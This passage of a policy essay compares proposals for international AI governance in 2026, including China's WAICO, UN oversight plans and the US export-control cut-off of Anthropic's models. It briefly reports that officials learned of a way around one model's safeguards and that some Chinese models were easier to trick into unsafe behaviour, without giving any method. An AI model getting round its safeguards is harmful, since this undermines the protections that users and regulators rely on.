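The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, write in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that 170 countries took part. They want developers to release new systems only after independent testing, and they want a trust fund to help poorer countries attend. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to create a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to lead the negotiations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues,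 2026) calls the choice of successor critical for this reason.

### What China's organisation offers

China has moved faster than the UN. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Less than a year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

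Eight more countries signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. India, the United States and the members of the EU are not among them. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories have nearly half of the world's people, but their share is closer to 40% based on national population figures.

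Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined WAICO's founding agreement. The organisation is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate standards and encourage open-source development. It will deal only with civilian AI. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let it audit a member, inspect a data centre or demand an incident report. It would therefore have something like the IAEA's job of spreading a technology, but not its job of checking how countries use it.

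Any state can apply to join WAICO, and its agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. If only three states had ratified it, two would form a quorum and could take decisions for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Companies may also give WAICO money if its council approves. This could weaken its independence, because a developer might help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products.

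In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes a much stronger WAICO, with binding safety standards and compliance checks borrowed from the IAEA and ICAO. Members would also get technology through a transfer fund and access to shared computing power. States would begin with a general treaty and add stricter duties later in separate protocols. The older organisations also gained their powers slowly, but the protocols that matter most for safety would be the easiest to postpone.

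Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks the organization (WAICO) mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the use of Chinese models than through official documents. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 fears that this will make state control of information seem normal. WAICO could also improve safety by encouraging stricter testing. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

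### A club, a coalition or everyone

The proposals of 2026 differ most in whom they would admit and what they could give an outsider in return.

| | US-led club | Coalition of democracies | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advocates | Altman, Hassabis | Amodei | Guterres, and China through WAICO |
| What an outsider gets | Access to American models | Access to shared AI supply chains and a say in common rules | A vote, training and perhaps warnings; WAICO adds Chinese technology |
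| Condition of entry | Following the standards | Being a trusted democratic ally | Few or none |
| Could China join? | Yes, if Washington agreed | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | One government controls the reward | It excludes the main rival | The UN has no frontier models to share |

The first two columns overlap, since Hassabis also wants to work with democracies. But OpenAI has backed a US-led body with China as a member, and a coalition based on shared democratic values would exclude China.

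Amodei's coalition would coordinate the management of AI risks, share critical supplies and tighten export controls on chips. Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that his proposal brings Anthropic closer to Washington's strategy of competing with China. They also point out that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but Fu's warning about cliques suggests that Beijing sees such coalitions similarly. In Boudreaux and colleagues' reading, the Soviet Union reacted to the Baruch Plan in much the same way.

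A closer precedent for the coalition is CoCom, through which Western governments kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. A similar arrangement could help protect chips and model weights. But it would not persuade China to regulate its developers, and it might convince Chinese officials that Western talk of safety is a cover for containment.

Whether a body can start without China depends on what it does. ICAO worked without the Soviet Union for 23 years because its standards made flights between members safer whether or not Soviet airlines followed them. Common tests and incident reports for AI would likewise help the countries that used them. But a treaty to limit nuclear weapons would have been of little use to the United States without the Soviet Union, and an agreement to slow frontier AI would not last long if Chinese developers, who are only months behind,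 did not slow down too. A body that might later want such an agreement should therefore set technical entry conditions that China could meet.

China and the United States have some common interests, as the superpowers did in the 1960s. Both presumably want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen. However, China promotes open-weight models, so the two governments would first have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

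The Trump administration prefers to deal with countries one at a time, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This need not prevent common standards. Since 1946 governments have traded air routes through two-country deals while relying on the same ICAO rules. They could negotiate access to AI models in the same way and still require the same safety tests. Such deals would favour countries with something to trade, so poorer ones would still need a body like the UN to give them warnings and help.

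### Is promised access a reliable reward?

A US-led club could attract members only if they trusted its promise of access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the company needed a licence to give access to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch the models off for all customers to comply.

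Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It objected that the government had not used a transparent and fair legal process.

On 26 June, the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). All of them were American, according to Chatham House. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced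 AI models*).

Close allies were treated no better than other countries. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released a newer version that the agency could not use (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The British government denied that the prime minister had asked for one, according to Miller's *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026).

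Some European politicians called the order an American "kill switch", but Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. Export control was the quickest legal tool they had, and that law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. This explanation is plausible, but a hospital in Lyon would have lost the model whatever the motive. Christakis accepts that Europe's dependence on American models is real, and adds that the government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

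Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage from the embargo to the loss of trust after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. By 2026 some 46 countries were publicly funding about 135 projects to build their own AI capacity. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in June that it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

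The anger also shows that foreign governments value access highly. How reliable it must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a country gains *V* a year from the best American models and *W* from the best open-weight ones, which it can use without joining anything. Following the club's rules costs it *C*, and *q* is the share of the time that its access works. Joining is worthwhile if

*q* × (*V* − *W*) > *C*

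If *V* is $10 billion, *W* is $6 billion and *C* is $2 billion, access has to work more than half the time. If open-weight models improve until *W* is $8 billion, even perfect access only just covers the cost of the rules. The formula leaves out the disruption caused by a sudden cut-off, which could be severe if it came during a cyberattack.

Open-weight models therefore weaken the club's offer even if they remain somewhat worse. Countries can count on keeping them because nobody can recall published weights. But these models also give countries little reason to join WAICO, since a country can download a Chinese model without signing the agreement. China could also stop publishing its newest models, and countries that relied on them would then be sure of keeping only the versions they already had.

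Nuclear suppliers have broken promises of access too. The United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station until 1993. In 1978, after India's nuclear test, Congress barred such exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. France took over the supply in 1982. Fears of similar cut-offs later led the IAEA to set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The reserve has held uranium since 2019, and a member that follows the safeguards rules can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons.

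An AI club could copy the reserve by keeping models on computers in several member countries, under joint control, for use if one government cut off access. Each copy would be a target for thieves, and developers would have to replace it every few months to keep it current. The United States would also have to approve the export of the weights in advance. A simpler protection would be a treaty requiring a government to give written reasons and several months' notice before withdrawing access from a member that had followed the rules. The treaty would need an exception for emergencies, and officials believed in June that they were dealing with one. It could at least require a government using the exception to show its evidence to the other members within days, and to restore access if an agreed panel of experts found the evidence too weak.
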